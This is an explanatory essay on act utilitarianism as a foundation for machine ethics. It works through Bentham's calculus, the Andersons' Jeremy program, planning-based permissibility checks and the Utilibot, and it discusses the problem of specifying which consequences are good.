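# Act utilitarianism as a basis for moral machines, and the problem of saying which consequences are good and bad

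## What act utilitarianism claims and why machine builders took it up

Act utilitarianism is the moral theory that an act is right if and only if no alternative open to the agent would yield more total welfare, with everyone's welfare counting equally. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The theory is a form of consequentialism, the view that rightness depends on consequences alone. The English reformer Jeremy Bentham set out its classic form in 1789, and philosophers have criticized and revised it ever since. From the 1990s it also interested people in machine ethics, the field concerned with making machines behave acceptably towards those they affect. The theory attracted them because a computer seems able to apply it, by adding up the good and bad that each possible act would bring about and choosing the act with the highest total. But someone must first specify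 which consequences are good, which are bad, and by how much.

In symbols, let T(a) be the total welfare that would result from act a. It is the sum p₁(a) + p₂(a) + … + pₙ(a), where each p stands for one individual's welfare. Act a is right if and only if T(a) ≥ T(b) for every act b that the agent could do instead. The test is comparative. An act that does a great deal of good is wrong if another available act would have done more, and an act that leaves everybody worse off than before is right if all the alternatives are worse still. If two acts tie for the highest total, both are right. (The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* requires the right act to beat every alternative, which, taken strictly, would leave no right act at all in a tie.)

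Act utilitarianism favours the action that produces the most total welfare, even if another action would benefit more people, so the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" misdescribes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* gives the example of someone buying ice cream for a party of ten, seven of whom like chocolate and three vanilla. If everyone enjoys their own flavour equally, the buyer should choose chocolate. But suppose each person gains welfare only from their own flavour, one unit for each chocolate lover and three for each vanilla lover. Chocolate then yields 7 units and vanilla 9, so the buyer should choose vanilla, even though most of the party prefers chocolate.

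### Claims that can come apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the version of act utilitarianism that Bentham and his successors held into eleven claims. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so one can accept some and reject others. Many rival theories arose this way.

Act utilitarians claim that only consequences matter. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, disagreed. He held that having made a promise is in itself a reason to keep it. He called this a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Act utilitarians also have reasons to keep promises, but only because of the effects of breaking them, such as disappointment and mistrust. If breaking a promise would produce even slightly more welfare, they have to break it, which Ross thought was plainly mistaken. J. J. C. Smart, whose defence of act utilitarianism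 opens Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism*, warns that if "having just kept a promise" counts as a consequence, the claim excludes nobody, since even Ross would be a utilitarian.

A further claim is that consequences matter only through their value. This needs stating because a theory can be consequentialist without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. That theory is consequentialist on a broad definition, because it makes rightness depend only on consequences, but it has no connection with anything good.

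Act utilitarians also judge an act by its own consequences, while motive consequentialists judge it by the consequences of the motive behind it. Rule utilitarians, who have been the more influential of the two dissenting groups, hold that an act is right if it conforms to a justified moral rule. A rule is justified if including it in the moral code would create more welfare than including some other rule or none. So a lie that does slightly more good than harm on one occasion can be right for an act utilitarian and wrong for a rule utilitarian, provided that a code forbidding lies creates more welfare than one permitting them whenever they seem useful.

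Smart called this "rule worship". A rule utilitarian presumably wants rules because they serve human happiness, so he saw no reason for her to obey one when she knows that breaking it would serve happiness better. Act utilitarians can keep rules of thumb, but they will not obey one when they know that doing so would reduce welfare. Smart borrowed another argument from the philosopher David Lyons. Whenever breaking a rule has the best results, that is a reason to add an exception for cases of the same sort. If this is done for every such case, the amended rules require exactly the acts that act utilitarianism requires. The argument is strong against anyone who chooses rules by asking what would happen if everybody obeyed them perfectly. It is weaker against those who ask what would happen if people accepted a rule and applied it with their usual errors, since exceptions invite misjudgment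 and a public that knows of them may lose trust. It is unclear how far this defence of rules applies to machines, because it rests on human weaknesses that a given machine may or may not share.

The requirement to do the best available act makes the theory very demanding. Suppose someone with dirty but serviceable shoes spends $100 on a new pair when a charity could have used the money to save a life. By this standard, the purchase was wrong, and so is much of what most people do in their free time. Satisficing consequentialists require only that an act do enough good. Scalar consequentialists drop the distinction between right and wrong and rank acts from better to worse. In a program, a scalar view might make no difference, because a machine that ranks its options and takes the top one behaves like an act utilitarian. A satisficing machine could stop searching at the first option that was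 good enough.

Act utilitarianism also claims that everyone counts equally. *Towards the Ethical Robot* (Gips, 1991), an early paper on which moral theory a robot could use, expresses this claim in a form that allows comparison with other theories. Each person's welfare pᵢ gets a weight wᵢ, and the value of a situation is ∑ wᵢpᵢ. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, an altruist gives himself 0 and others a positive weight, and a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Giving more weight to people who are badly off results in, roughly, prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. Smart pointed out that the altruist's weights cannot serve as a rule for everyone, though they may seem nobler than the utilitarian's. If two men each insist on letting the other through a door first, neither will go through.

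### The right and the good

None of these claims settles what welfare is. Smart observed that an act utilitarian has to evaluate first the consequences and then, on that basis, the acts that would lead to them. Ross could agree with a utilitarian that A has better consequences than B and still refuse to do A because he had promised to do B. Two utilitarians can agree that the best consequences decide the matter and still disagree about which consequences are best. Act utilitarianism is mostly what philosophers call a theory of the right, an account of which acts one ought to do, rather than a theory of the good, an account of which things are good.

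A theory of the good has to name things that are good or bad in themselves. Suppose a patient takes a medicine, which is good because it restores her health. Hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only intrinsic good and displeasure the only intrinsic bad, would say that health is good because a healthy person is free of pain and able to enjoy things. They would give no further reason why pain is bad, because they think it is bad in itself. Medicine and health, on their view, are instrumental goods, good only because of what they lead to. One thing can have both kinds of value. A visit to the dentist is intrinsically bad while it hurts, but instrumentally good if it prevents months of toothache.

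Where the chain stops affects the sum, because only intrinsic value belongs in the total, and instrumental goods count through their effects. A hedonistic program that gave points for a patient's health and more points for her relief from pain would count one benefit twice. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people consider health an intrinsic good, along with honesty and knowledge. They would want the program to count both. If a treatment corrected a defect that the patient would never have felt and that would never have shortened her life, hedonists would see no gain to her, but people who value health for itself would see some.

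The same gap appears in a case where nobody disputes the facts. A dying woman wants to know her prognosis, and the news will make her last weeks less pleasant. If we ignore the effects on everyone else, what her doctor should do depends on what welfare is. If welfare is pleasure, he should keep quiet. If it is the satisfaction of a person's preferences, he should tell her, assuming she wants to know more than she wants a pleasant few weeks. If knowledge is good for people whether or not they enjoy it, he may have a reason to tell her even if she never asked. All three verdicts rely on the principle that the best act is the right one, but that principle gives no verdict without a theory of the good. It could even be combined with a theory that measures good by the number of goats. That version would be easier to program than one based on welfare, which is a reason not to treat ease of computation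 as evidence for a moral theory.

Over two centuries, utilitarians have changed their account of what is good much more than their account of what is right. Bentham counted only pleasure and pain, so push-pin, a simple game, was as good as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. Writers also credit him with the maxim that every man is "to count for one, nobody for more than one". In 1861, John Stuart Mill ranked some pleasures above others in quality. Henry Sidgwick kept pleasure as the sole good but argued for the utilitarian principle from axioms he considered self-evident, including that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. G. E. Moore added beauty and knowledge to the list of goods in 1903. Bentham and Mill had applied the principle sometimes to acts and sometimes to rules, and the distinction became sharp only in the late 1950s, when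 Richard Brandt introduced the terms "act" and "rule" utilitarianism. Smart adopted Brandt's terms and described his own project as Sidgwick "in a modern dress". He kept much the same principle but presented it as the expression of a benevolent attitude instead of a self-evident truth.

When Smart stated the doctrine, he set aside the question of what "best" means. He could do so because he was writing for sympathetic and benevolent readers who, he supposed, very likely already agreed with him about which consequences are good, and he expected their remaining differences to change few practical decisions outside science fiction. A machine has no such sense of which consequences are good, so its designer has to supply one.

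### Why it appealed to machine builders

Gips, a computer scientist, listed four things that a robot would need in order to reason about consequences: a way to describe its situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict the situation each action would lead to, and a way to evaluate that situation. Only the evaluation is specific to ethics, since any planning program needs the other three. Act utilitarianism attracted engineers partly because it fits a design they knew and confines moral philosophy to a single function.

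In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), a philosopher and two computer scientists, wanted a theory that tells an agent how to act. They set four tests for it: it should be consistent, give an answer in any dilemma, be possible for people to follow, and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. A theory with a single principle has an advantage on the first test, because several principles can conflict. They began with hedonistic act utilitarianism, which they called "the one theory that clearly attempts to make ethics computable", and wrote a program called Jeremy that multiplies and adds a user's estimates of pleasure and displeasure. They thought an ideal version might do better than a person, since it would calculate strictly where people estimate, be impartial, and consider every possible action. They judged that the theory could pass every test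 except agreement with expert intuition, which it failed because it can permit violations of individual rights. They then moved to a system of several duties modelled on Ross's.

Impartiality is probably the strongest of these advantages. People favour themselves and their families, while a program can give equal weight to everyone's welfare when adding it up. But the program is impartial only among those whom someone has chosen to include in the calculation.

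Computability is more contentious. *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, a robot builder's post on Robohub, concludes that a robot with consequentialist ethics seems buildable, whereas it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or virtues. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes consequentialism as inherently algorithmic. Gips had doubts from the start. He wrote that consequentialist theories might seem the most "scientific" choice "at first glance", but he saw a tremendous problem in predicting people's happiness in a form that anyone could add up or even compare, and duty-based theories struck him as more hopeful. The two sides have different parts of the job in mind. Adding up the numbers is trivial once a programmer has them, while resolving a clash between duties is hard. But a programmer who lacks the numbers can at least start from a rule such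 as "don't deceive". Builders also use the theory differently from most utilitarians, who offer it as a criterion of rightness, a statement of what makes acts right. A program like Jeremy uses it as a decision procedure, though Bentham did not expect anyone to run the calculation before every moral judgment.

These builders were aiming at explicit ethical agents, one of four kinds that Moor (2006) distinguished in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* and illustrated in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007). An ethical impact agent only has effects that matter morally, like a watch that helps its owner keep appointments. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, such as a cash machine that must pay out the right amount or an aircraft with a device that warns the pilot when the ground is near. An explicit ethical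 agent represents ethical principles and reasons from them about what to do in varied situations. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor thought that researchers should aim at the explicit kind, which he still called futuristic in 2007. The scheme remains in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

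Act utilitarianism suits an explicit agent well. Its principle is short enough to write down and covers situations that no designer foresaw. The machine can also justify its choice by displaying the options and their totals. Moor conceded, however, that the line between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree, and Jeremy is an example. Its rule for adding is explicit, but the designers chose pleasure as the thing to add and built that choice in, like a cash machine's daily withdrawal limit.

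Decisions of this kind are easy to miss. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that even the common wish for AI to be "beneficial" subtly implies a commitment to consequentialist ethics, and the word does not specify who should benefit or in what respect. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, examined proposals to organise artificial moral agents around utilitarian theories and found numerous "free variables" on which people's intuitions conflict. Some researchers have since moved away from starting with a theory. Stenseke, in a doctoral thesis, argues for developing moral machines "bottom-up", with attention to the human practices in which they will operate.

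Anderson and Anderson (2011) note in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics* that one needs to know what counts as a good and a bad consequence before doing the arithmetic. They then turn to the hedonist's answer, pleasure and displeasure, and to scales one might use to measure them. There are several other answers, and a machine would add up something different under each. This leaves open which things are good and bad in themselves, for whom, and in what amounts, and whether anyone can state the answer precisely enough for a machine to act on it.

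## The calculation and the inputs it needs

Suppose Ada and Ben share a house with a domestic robot that has a free afternoon. It could take Ada on an outing, which Ben might resent, or mend Ben's broken chair, which would disappoint Ada. To choose as an act utilitarian would, the robot needs the four things Gips lists: a description of the situation, a set of possible actions, a prediction of how each action would affect Ada and Ben, and a way to evaluate the results.

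Gips counted only the evaluator as the ethical part, although he acknowledged the "extreme difficulty" of writing a program that predicts an action's effects. Two robots with the same description, list of actions and predictions could still choose differently if one gave Ada and Ben equal weights in Gips's weighted sum ∑ wᵢpᵢ and the other set Ben's weight to 0.

A designer makes some ethical choices before the evaluator runs. The designer has to decide what the description records, and the evaluator can't weigh anything the description omits. If the robot keeps track of chairs and calendars but has no entry for loneliness, an afternoon that leaves Ben lonely will score no worse for it. The list of actions matters too, because the robot can't choose an option it never generates.

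### Jeremy's arithmetic

Jeremy, the Andersons' program for hedonistic act utilitarianism, does the evaluator's job and leaves the rest to its user. (The Andersons' project website, Machine Ethics, dates it to a 2004 workshop.) The user enters the available actions and the people whom each would affect. For every person and every action, the user then estimates:

- the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure, on a scale from 2 to −2
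- its duration, for example in days
- the probability that it will occur.

The estimates can be rough. In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020), the program turns the user's answers into numbers. For each action, it multiplies intensity, duration and probability for each person, then adds up the products. The right action is the one with the highest total.

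For Ada and Ben, the entries might look like this:

| Action | Person | Intensity | Days | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outing | Ada | +2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Outing | Ben | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Repair | Ben | +1 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Repair | Ada | −1 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

The outing scores 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 and the repair scores 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.5, so the robot should repair the chair. Ada's outing gives the most intense pleasure, but Ben's milder comfort from the repaired chair lasts three times as long.

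Each multiplication carries an assumption. Multiplying intensity by duration makes one day at +2 worth exactly as much as two days at +1. Someone might reasonably think that a single memorable day is worth more than two mildly pleasant ones, but the formula has no room for that opinion. (What the steps on the scale mean, and whether Ada's +1 is the same size as Ben's, is a separate problem.)

An expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Multiplying the value of the predicted feeling by its probability gives the expected value only if the alternative is no feeling at all. Ada has a 0.9 chance of enjoying the outing, and the formula treats the remaining 0.1 as neutral. If that 0.1 is instead the chance of a miserable, rainy day, valued at −2, her expected value falls from 1.8 to 1.6 and the outing's total falls to 1.1. Jeremy's formula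 has only one entry per person for each action, so the user would have to work this out beforehand and adjust the estimate.

### What became of Bentham's seven dimensions

*Breaking Bad News in the Era of Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Medicine* (2022), which applies Bentham's calculus to the disclosure of diagnoses, lists his seven dimensions as intensity, duration, certainty, propinquity, fecundity, purity and extent. The Jeremy program uses four of them. It includes intensity and duration under their own names, treats certainty as probability, and accounts for extent, the number of people affected, by adding up everyone's results. It omits propinquity, fecundity and purity.

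Fecundity is the chance that a pleasure will lead to more pleasure, or a pain to more pain. Purity is the chance that a feeling won't lead to its opposite, though LibreTexts' *Hedonic Calculus* defines it more simply as whether any pain comes with the pleasure. Ada's outing would be fecund if she made a friend she enjoyed seeing again, and impure if she came home sunburnt.

Leaving out fecundity and purity matters less than it seems to. A teaching page from Lander University quotes Bentham's instruction to take account of each pain that an act produces after the first effect, and he says that these later pains constitute "the impurity of the first pleasure". On this reading, fecundity and purity are further pleasures and pains for the calculator to add. Someone who had listed every later effect would not need a separate purity score, and including one would count the sunburn twice. But Jeremy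 allows only one entry per person, so there is nowhere to enter the sunburn. If Ada had a 0.3 chance of two days at −1, a full calculation would lower the outing's score by another 0.6 and make the repair clearly the better choice.

Jeremy's formula also drops propinquity, or nearness in time, which no list of later effects can replace. A pleasure next year counts for as much as an equally intense, long and probable pleasure this afternoon. If Ben were about to go away for a month and could only use his chair when he got back, the repair would still score 2.4 for him. Many utilitarians would approve. Sidgwick, for example, thought that the mere date of a pleasure gives no reason to care more or less about it. And if distant pleasures matter less only because they are less certain, the formula already accounts for that by including probability.

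People often prefer to have their pleasures soon. The Lander page raises the question of how one might derive a weighting from a person's indifference curve, which plots how much later pleasure the person would accept in place of a given amount now. Such a curve would measure how impatient Ben is, but it can't settle whether a machine should give weight to his impatience.

### Facts, forecasts and value judgments

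Inputs throughout the calculation divide in the same way. Some are facts, some are forecasts, some are judgments about what matters, and a few are mixtures of these.

| Input or rule | Kind | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Fact | The chair is broken |
| Actions | Fact about what is possible, plus a choice of what to list | Outing or repair |
| People affected | Forecast, plus a value judgment about who counts | Ada and Ben, but not the neighbour's dog |
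| Intensity | Forecast of a feeling, plus a value judgment about how much it should score | +2 for Ada's outing |
| Duration | Forecast | Three days of comfort for Ben |
| Probability | Forecast | 0.8 that the repair pleases him |
| Scoring only pleasure and displeasure | Value judgment | No points for what Ada might learn on the outing |
| Multiplying intensity by duration | Value judgment | One day at +2 equals two at +1 |
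| Equal weights, no discount for delay | Value judgment | Ben's comfort counts fully, whenever it comes |

Jeremy receives hardly any plain facts. The user looks at the chair, predicts how Ben will feel without the program's help, and types in +1, three days and 0.8. The program is not told that the chair is broken.

Forecasts can at least be corrected. If the repair delights Ben for a week, the estimate of three days was too low, and a machine that kept records could do better next time. But watching Ben for a year wouldn't settle in the same way whether only pleasure should count or whether delay matters. The Andersons regard the missing information as a challenge for AI research in general, separable from computing the right act, and they point out that a human being would need the same information to follow the theory. This is a fair answer about durations and probabilities, but a weaker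 one about the value judgments, because better sensors and predictions wouldn't supply them.

Intensity is the hardest input to classify because it combines a prediction with a value judgment. A user who enters +2 for Ada is predicting that she will enjoy herself a great deal, which could be wrong. The user is also deciding how much that enjoyment is worth against Ben's +1, probably without noticing that these are two separate judgments.

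### How much a machine improves the calculation

Ada and Ben's afternoon is a small test of the Andersons' claim that a machine has the advantages of doing exact sums, being impartial and considering a wider range of actions.

Exact arithmetic adds little here, since anyone can check by hand that 1.5 is more than 1.3. The estimates are a much larger source of error than the sums. Raising Ben's intensity by a single step, from +1 to +2, would add 2.4 to the repair's total, which is twelve times the margin between the two actions. Exact arithmetic helps more as the number of people and options grows. The Andersons had in mind the decisions of a president or the head of a large corporation, which affect so many people that adding up the effects by hand would take too long. Even there, exact sums of rough guesses give rough answers that look more precise than they are. The Montreal AI Ethics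 Institute article goes too far in claiming that a machine's computation of utility is more reliable than human moral arithmetic could ever be. The claim is plausible for the addition, but Jeremy doesn't compute how much pleasure anybody will feel.

The same gap weakens Jeremy's impartiality. Jeremy gives everyone's product the same weight, but a person supplies the numbers that go into it. Suppose Ada enters them and, because she doubts the robot's carpentry, puts Ben's chance of being pleased at 0.7 instead of 0.8. The repair now scores 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2, and the outing scores higher. Ada can cause this without lying, just by being a little pessimistic about the option she doesn't want, as people tend to be. A machine that made its own forecasts might avoid this kind of bias, though it could have others. With Jeremy, Ben can at least see the 0.7 and dispute it, which he couldn't do if Ada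 had simply announced that the outing was best for everyone.

Jeremy evaluates only the actions that the user enters. The Andersons imagined a later adviser that would prompt people to think of alternatives and of others who might be affected. Such prompts could matter more than the arithmetic. Suppose the robot could mend the chair and still have time to take Ada for a short walk, which would give her +1 for a day with a probability of 0.9. That plan scores 2.4 + 0.9 = 3.3, more than double either of the original options, but a user who compared only the outing and the repair would not discover it, however exact and impartial the comparison.

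Jeremy established that a program, given a set of options and correct forecasts, can find the action that hedonistic act utilitarianism favours. Anderson and Anderson (2011) make a broader claim about this early work in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, saying it established that a program can use a well-known theory to compute the ethically correct action in a dilemma.

### Where other programs get their values

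Planning programs come closer to generating their own alternatives. A planner starts with a description of the world and a set of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions, called a plan, that reaches a goal. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel formalized several ethical principles so that a program can check whether a plan satisfies them. Under their act-utilitarian principle, a plan is permissible if and only if no reachable state has higher utility than the plan's final state.

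They had a good reason to judge whole plans instead of single actions. To mend Ben's chair, the robot may first have to take it apart, which leaves him worse off for an hour. Checking each action in isolation would forbid that first step, even though the repair is worthwhile overall.

Whoever models the problem supplies the utilities as part of the input. They assign a number to each fact, and the value of a final state is the sum of the numbers for the facts that hold in it. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. They give the survival of the five a utility of 5 and their deaths −5. The one person's survival gets 1 and his death −1. If the bystander pulls the lever, the total is 5 − 1 = 4. If he doesn't, it is 1 − 5 = −4. So he should pull it. But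 in choosing these numbers, the modeller has already decided that lives are what matters here, that each counts the same, and that their values can be added. If all the signs were reversed, the program would still run without error, but it would rank leaving the lever alone above pulling it.

The modeller must also decide which passing events to record as lasting facts, and this decision is easier to overlook. Because only the final state counts, anything that happens along the way and leaves no trace has no value. If the plan ends a week after the outing, Ada's enjoyment is over, and the outing adds no value for her unless the modeller has included a lasting fact such as "Ada has had a day out". Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that this is the modeller's responsibility. A hedonist would need to add such a fact for every pleasure and pain, since those are rarely still going on when a plan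 ends.

Searching for alternatives can also take a lot of computation. To show that a plan is impermissible on the utilitarian principle, a program has to find a better state and a way of reaching it, which is itself a planning problem. Lindner and colleagues proved that this check is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Every known method for such problems can take exponentially long in the worst case. Thirty yes-or-no facts already allow over a billion combinations. By contrast, a program needs only one pass through a plan to check that it contains no action the modeller has marked as bad in itself. The PSPACE result describes the worst case, and a household with a few options might pose no difficulty. Act utilitarianism is easy to compute when someone has already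 listed the options, but the result undercuts the idea that it is the easy theory to compute in general.

Logic programs, which derive conclusions from stated facts and rules, depend on their authors in much the same way. Lindner and colleagues describe a 2015 system by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia that represents trolley cases as events over time and tests them against the principle of double effect, which permits some harm as a side effect but not as a means. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, list later work by the same group among seven applied frameworks that use utilitarianism. Such a program can show that a verdict follows from its premises, but it can't check whether a premise such as "a death is bad" is true, or how bad a death is compared with an injury.

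Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* describes a robot that can sense a hole in the ground and a human heading towards it. The robot can stand still, turn left, go straight ahead or turn right. It stays safe if it stands still or turns left, but the human falls in. If it turns right, it collides with the human and stops them short of the hole. Its designers scored the danger to each party from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous). A fall scores 10 for whoever falls, and a low-speed collision scores 4 for both. The robot chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human, so it turns right.

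That rule isn't act utilitarian, because it puts the human first. Adding both scores with equal weights happens to give the same answer, since the collision totals 8 and standing still totals 10. But if the designers had scored the same collision at 6 for each party, its total would be 12, and a robot that minimized the total would stand still and let the human fall.

Rautenbach and Keet make the values an explicit setting by storing ethical theories in files, so that the same machine can switch between utilitarianism, egoism and others. They imagine a "chocobot" whose obese owner asks for another batch of muffins. In egoist mode it bakes them because they satisfy the owner, but in utilitarian mode it refuses because of the healthcare costs to society. The refusal assumes that the costs of one more batch outweigh the owner's satisfaction, but Rautenbach and Keet give no figures for either.

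*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) gives each agent a profile that sets a minimum for every value it holds, such as privacy or security. A state of affairs is acceptable to the agent only if it meets all the minimums that apply, so extra security can't make up for too little privacy, as it could if the values were added together. The framework is consequentialist but not utilitarian, because the agent pursues its own values and not everyone's welfare. It takes the profile as given, and Wyner and colleagues say they aren't trying to build a machine that finds the best moral position.

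In all of these systems, people supply the values. Jeremy's designers chose pleasure and left the user to enter the amounts, while a planner's modeller chooses both. This isn't a defect in the programs as such, since human beings also get their values from somewhere, and a formal system that accepts any values is useful for seeing what each set would imply. But the label "utilitarian" then describes only the last step, in which the program picks the option with the highest total. Woodgate and Ajmeri, who reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science, conclude that putting a principle into practice requires a definition of welfare, to make clear what the principle aims at. A model can also learn the numbers from people's judgments instead of having someone write them down. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), models learned to score scenarios by their pleasantness.

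The most determined attempt to base the numbers on something other than a designer's opinion is the Utilibot, a household robot that Cloos (2005) described in *The Utilibot Project*. It would mop floors, make tea and watch over one user's health. Cloos used act utilitarianism as the criterion of what is right and expected utility as the robot's procedure for deciding what to do. Networks of conditional probabilities would supply the forecasts, such as the chance of a fall given a wet floor or of a stroke given high blood pressure, with figures drawn from medical experts, case studies and statistics.

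For the values, Cloos proposed a scale from −1000, for death, to +1000, for optimal vital signs. A body temperature above 108°F would score −1000 because it is fatal, and 104°F might score −800. He argued that this avoids arbitrariness, because the healthy range for a vital sign is a fact about the species. Physiologists can show that normal blood pressure is about 120/80 and that a fever of 104°F is dangerous, but not that the fever is four-fifths as bad as death on a scale with perfect health at the other end.

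The number matters because the robot multiplies it by probabilities. Suppose the user has that fever, and a treatment offers a 15% chance of perfect health and an 85% chance of death. Its expected utility is 0.15 × 1000 − 0.85 × 1000 = −700. That is better than −800, so a robot that treated these figures as the final value of each outcome would give the treatment. Cloos meant −800 only as an illustration, and nobody would keep it after seeing this result. But any replacement would also imply some risk of death worth taking to cure a fever, and the designer can't determine what that risk should be by measuring the user's temperature.

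The designer builds in other values by setting rewards in advance. During an emergency, reaching the phone earns a high reward, so that the robot won't take a slow and cautious route. Spraying a worktop that has food on it earns a negative reward. When speed conflicts with safety, these rewards determine the trade-off.

Cloos expected later versions to improve on this, and he planned to change the definition of good that they used. The first Utilibot promotes bodily health. The second would measure utility by pleasure and pain, using a questionnaire about how healthy the user feels, and the third would aim at something close to happiness and take a second person into account. The first two robots would both choose actions by maximizing expected utility, but a miserable user with perfect blood pressure would be a success by the first robot's standard and a failure by the second's.

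## Pleasure and pain as the only good and bad

Cloos planned for his second Utilibot to measure utility by pleasure and pain, the only things that hedonists count as good or bad in themselves. Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, places this view among the oldest philosophical doctrines still defended, dating it to the Indian philosopher Cārvāka around 600 BCE. The view differs from psychological hedonism, the claim that people only ever pursue pleasure. A hedonist can accept that people also pursue fame and revenge for their own sake and still hold that only pleasure is good in itself.

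### The case for hedonism

Hedonists can start from how pleasure and pain feel. A toothache seems bad while it lasts, whatever it leads to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that pleasure would be good to experience even if it led to no other benefit. This is a strong argument that pleasure is good, which few people deny, but it doesn't show that pleasure is the only good.

In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble defends the "nothing else" part by relying on the experience requirement, the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what that being's experience is like. If a friend insults you behind your back and you never feel any effect of it, the principle implies that your life has gone no worse. However, Weijers (2013) remarks in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* that people without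 philosophical training answer confidently when asked about the principle in general, then often contradict themselves when he asks about the insult. Even if the principle is true, it shows only that all goods must make a difference to experience. Someone could accept it and still think that an interesting experience is better than a dull one that is equally pleasant.

Hedonism is also attractive because it is simple. A program that counts only pleasure and pain never has to weigh friendship against knowledge. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hedonists still count two things, because pleasure is more than the absence of pain. People sometimes feel neither, and sometimes both at once. The program therefore needs a rule for how much pleasure outweighs a given amount of pain.

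Hedonists also try to explain why things other than pleasure and pain seem good or bad in themselves. Smart imagined a universe with a single inhabitant, a sadist who falsely believes that others are in torment and delights in it. Moore would have preferred a universe whose one inhabitant had the same false belief and grieved. Smart preferred the sadist, who is happy and can't hurt anyone. He suggested that we recoil from the sadist because sadists in our world invariably do harm, so we confuse our dislike of the results of sadism with a dislike of sadism itself. In the same way, someone who got an electric shock every time they tasted cheese would come to find cheese disgusting.

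This shows how the repugnance could arise even if the sadist's pleasure were perfectly good, but not that the repugnance is mistaken. It also works less well on other examples, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's case of a man whose wife contracts a horrible disease. He then gets less pleasure from her, but his love for her doesn't seem any less valuable.

### What a machine would have to detect

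Jeremy doesn't need a definition of pleasure because its user enters the amount as a number. A robot that made its own estimates would need criteria for identifying pleasure.

If pleasure is a distinct feeling, as warmth is, the robot would have to detect that feeling and its strength. But enjoyable experiences don't seem to have a feeling in common. Smart notes that the pleasure of eating an ice cream involves a certain physical sensation, while the pleasure of golf or symbolic logic does not. A robot that detected only that sensation would therefore fail to detect the pleasure of golf or logic.

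On another view, any experience is a pleasure if the person having it likes it. Smart borrows a version of this from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that you enjoy yourself to the extent that you want to be doing what you are doing and don't want to be doing anything else. This covers both golf and ice cream, and it explains why a golfer who keeps thinking about his tax return isn't enjoying himself much. The view is also supported by pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, thinks that such pain isn't very bad morally, which suggests that an implicit wish for pain to stop is part of what makes it bad.

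But Ryle's version defines enjoyment by wanting, and people can want things that they don't enjoy. A gambler at a slot machine may want only to keep playing and still be miserable. A defender could say that liking differs from wanting, but would then have to say what liking is, and calling it "a pleasant feeling" would return to the first account.

Neuroscience gives some support for separating pleasure from desire. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) summarizes work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues. In this account, pleasure is a "gloss" that brain regions called hedonic hotspots add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. The neural activity that encodes a sweet taste isn't pleasant until a hotspot adds further activity. Desire depends on a different system, which uses dopamine.

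These findings count against treating pleasure as one more sensation alongside sweetness and warmth. They don't settle which of the two accounts is right, because the gloss could be a feeling that ice cream and golf share, or it could be what liking consists of in the brain. They matter more for a machine that has to judge pleasure from behaviour. Smart describes an experiment in which the psychologists Olds and Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. Some rats ignored food and pressed every few seconds for hours, which Smart took as proof that the current gave them pleasure. If wanting and liking are separate, the pressing proves only that the rats wanted the current. A robot that inferred Ada's pleasure from how often she reached for her phone could also mistake wanting for liking.

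### Whether pain cancels pleasure

Jeremy's scale runs from +2 to −2, so one unit of displeasure cancels one unit of pleasure. Not every hedonist would accept that rate. Let P be the total pleasure an act produces, D the total displeasure, and k the weight on displeasure:

T = P − kD

Jeremy sets k, the weight of displeasure relative to pleasure, at 1. In the example of the robot's free afternoon, the outing scores 1.8 − 0.5k and the repair 2.4 − 0.9k, so the repair scores higher if k is below 1.5 and the outing scores higher if k is above it. A designer who thought displeasure twice as important as pleasure would therefore send Ada on her outing, even with the same forecasts for her and Ben.

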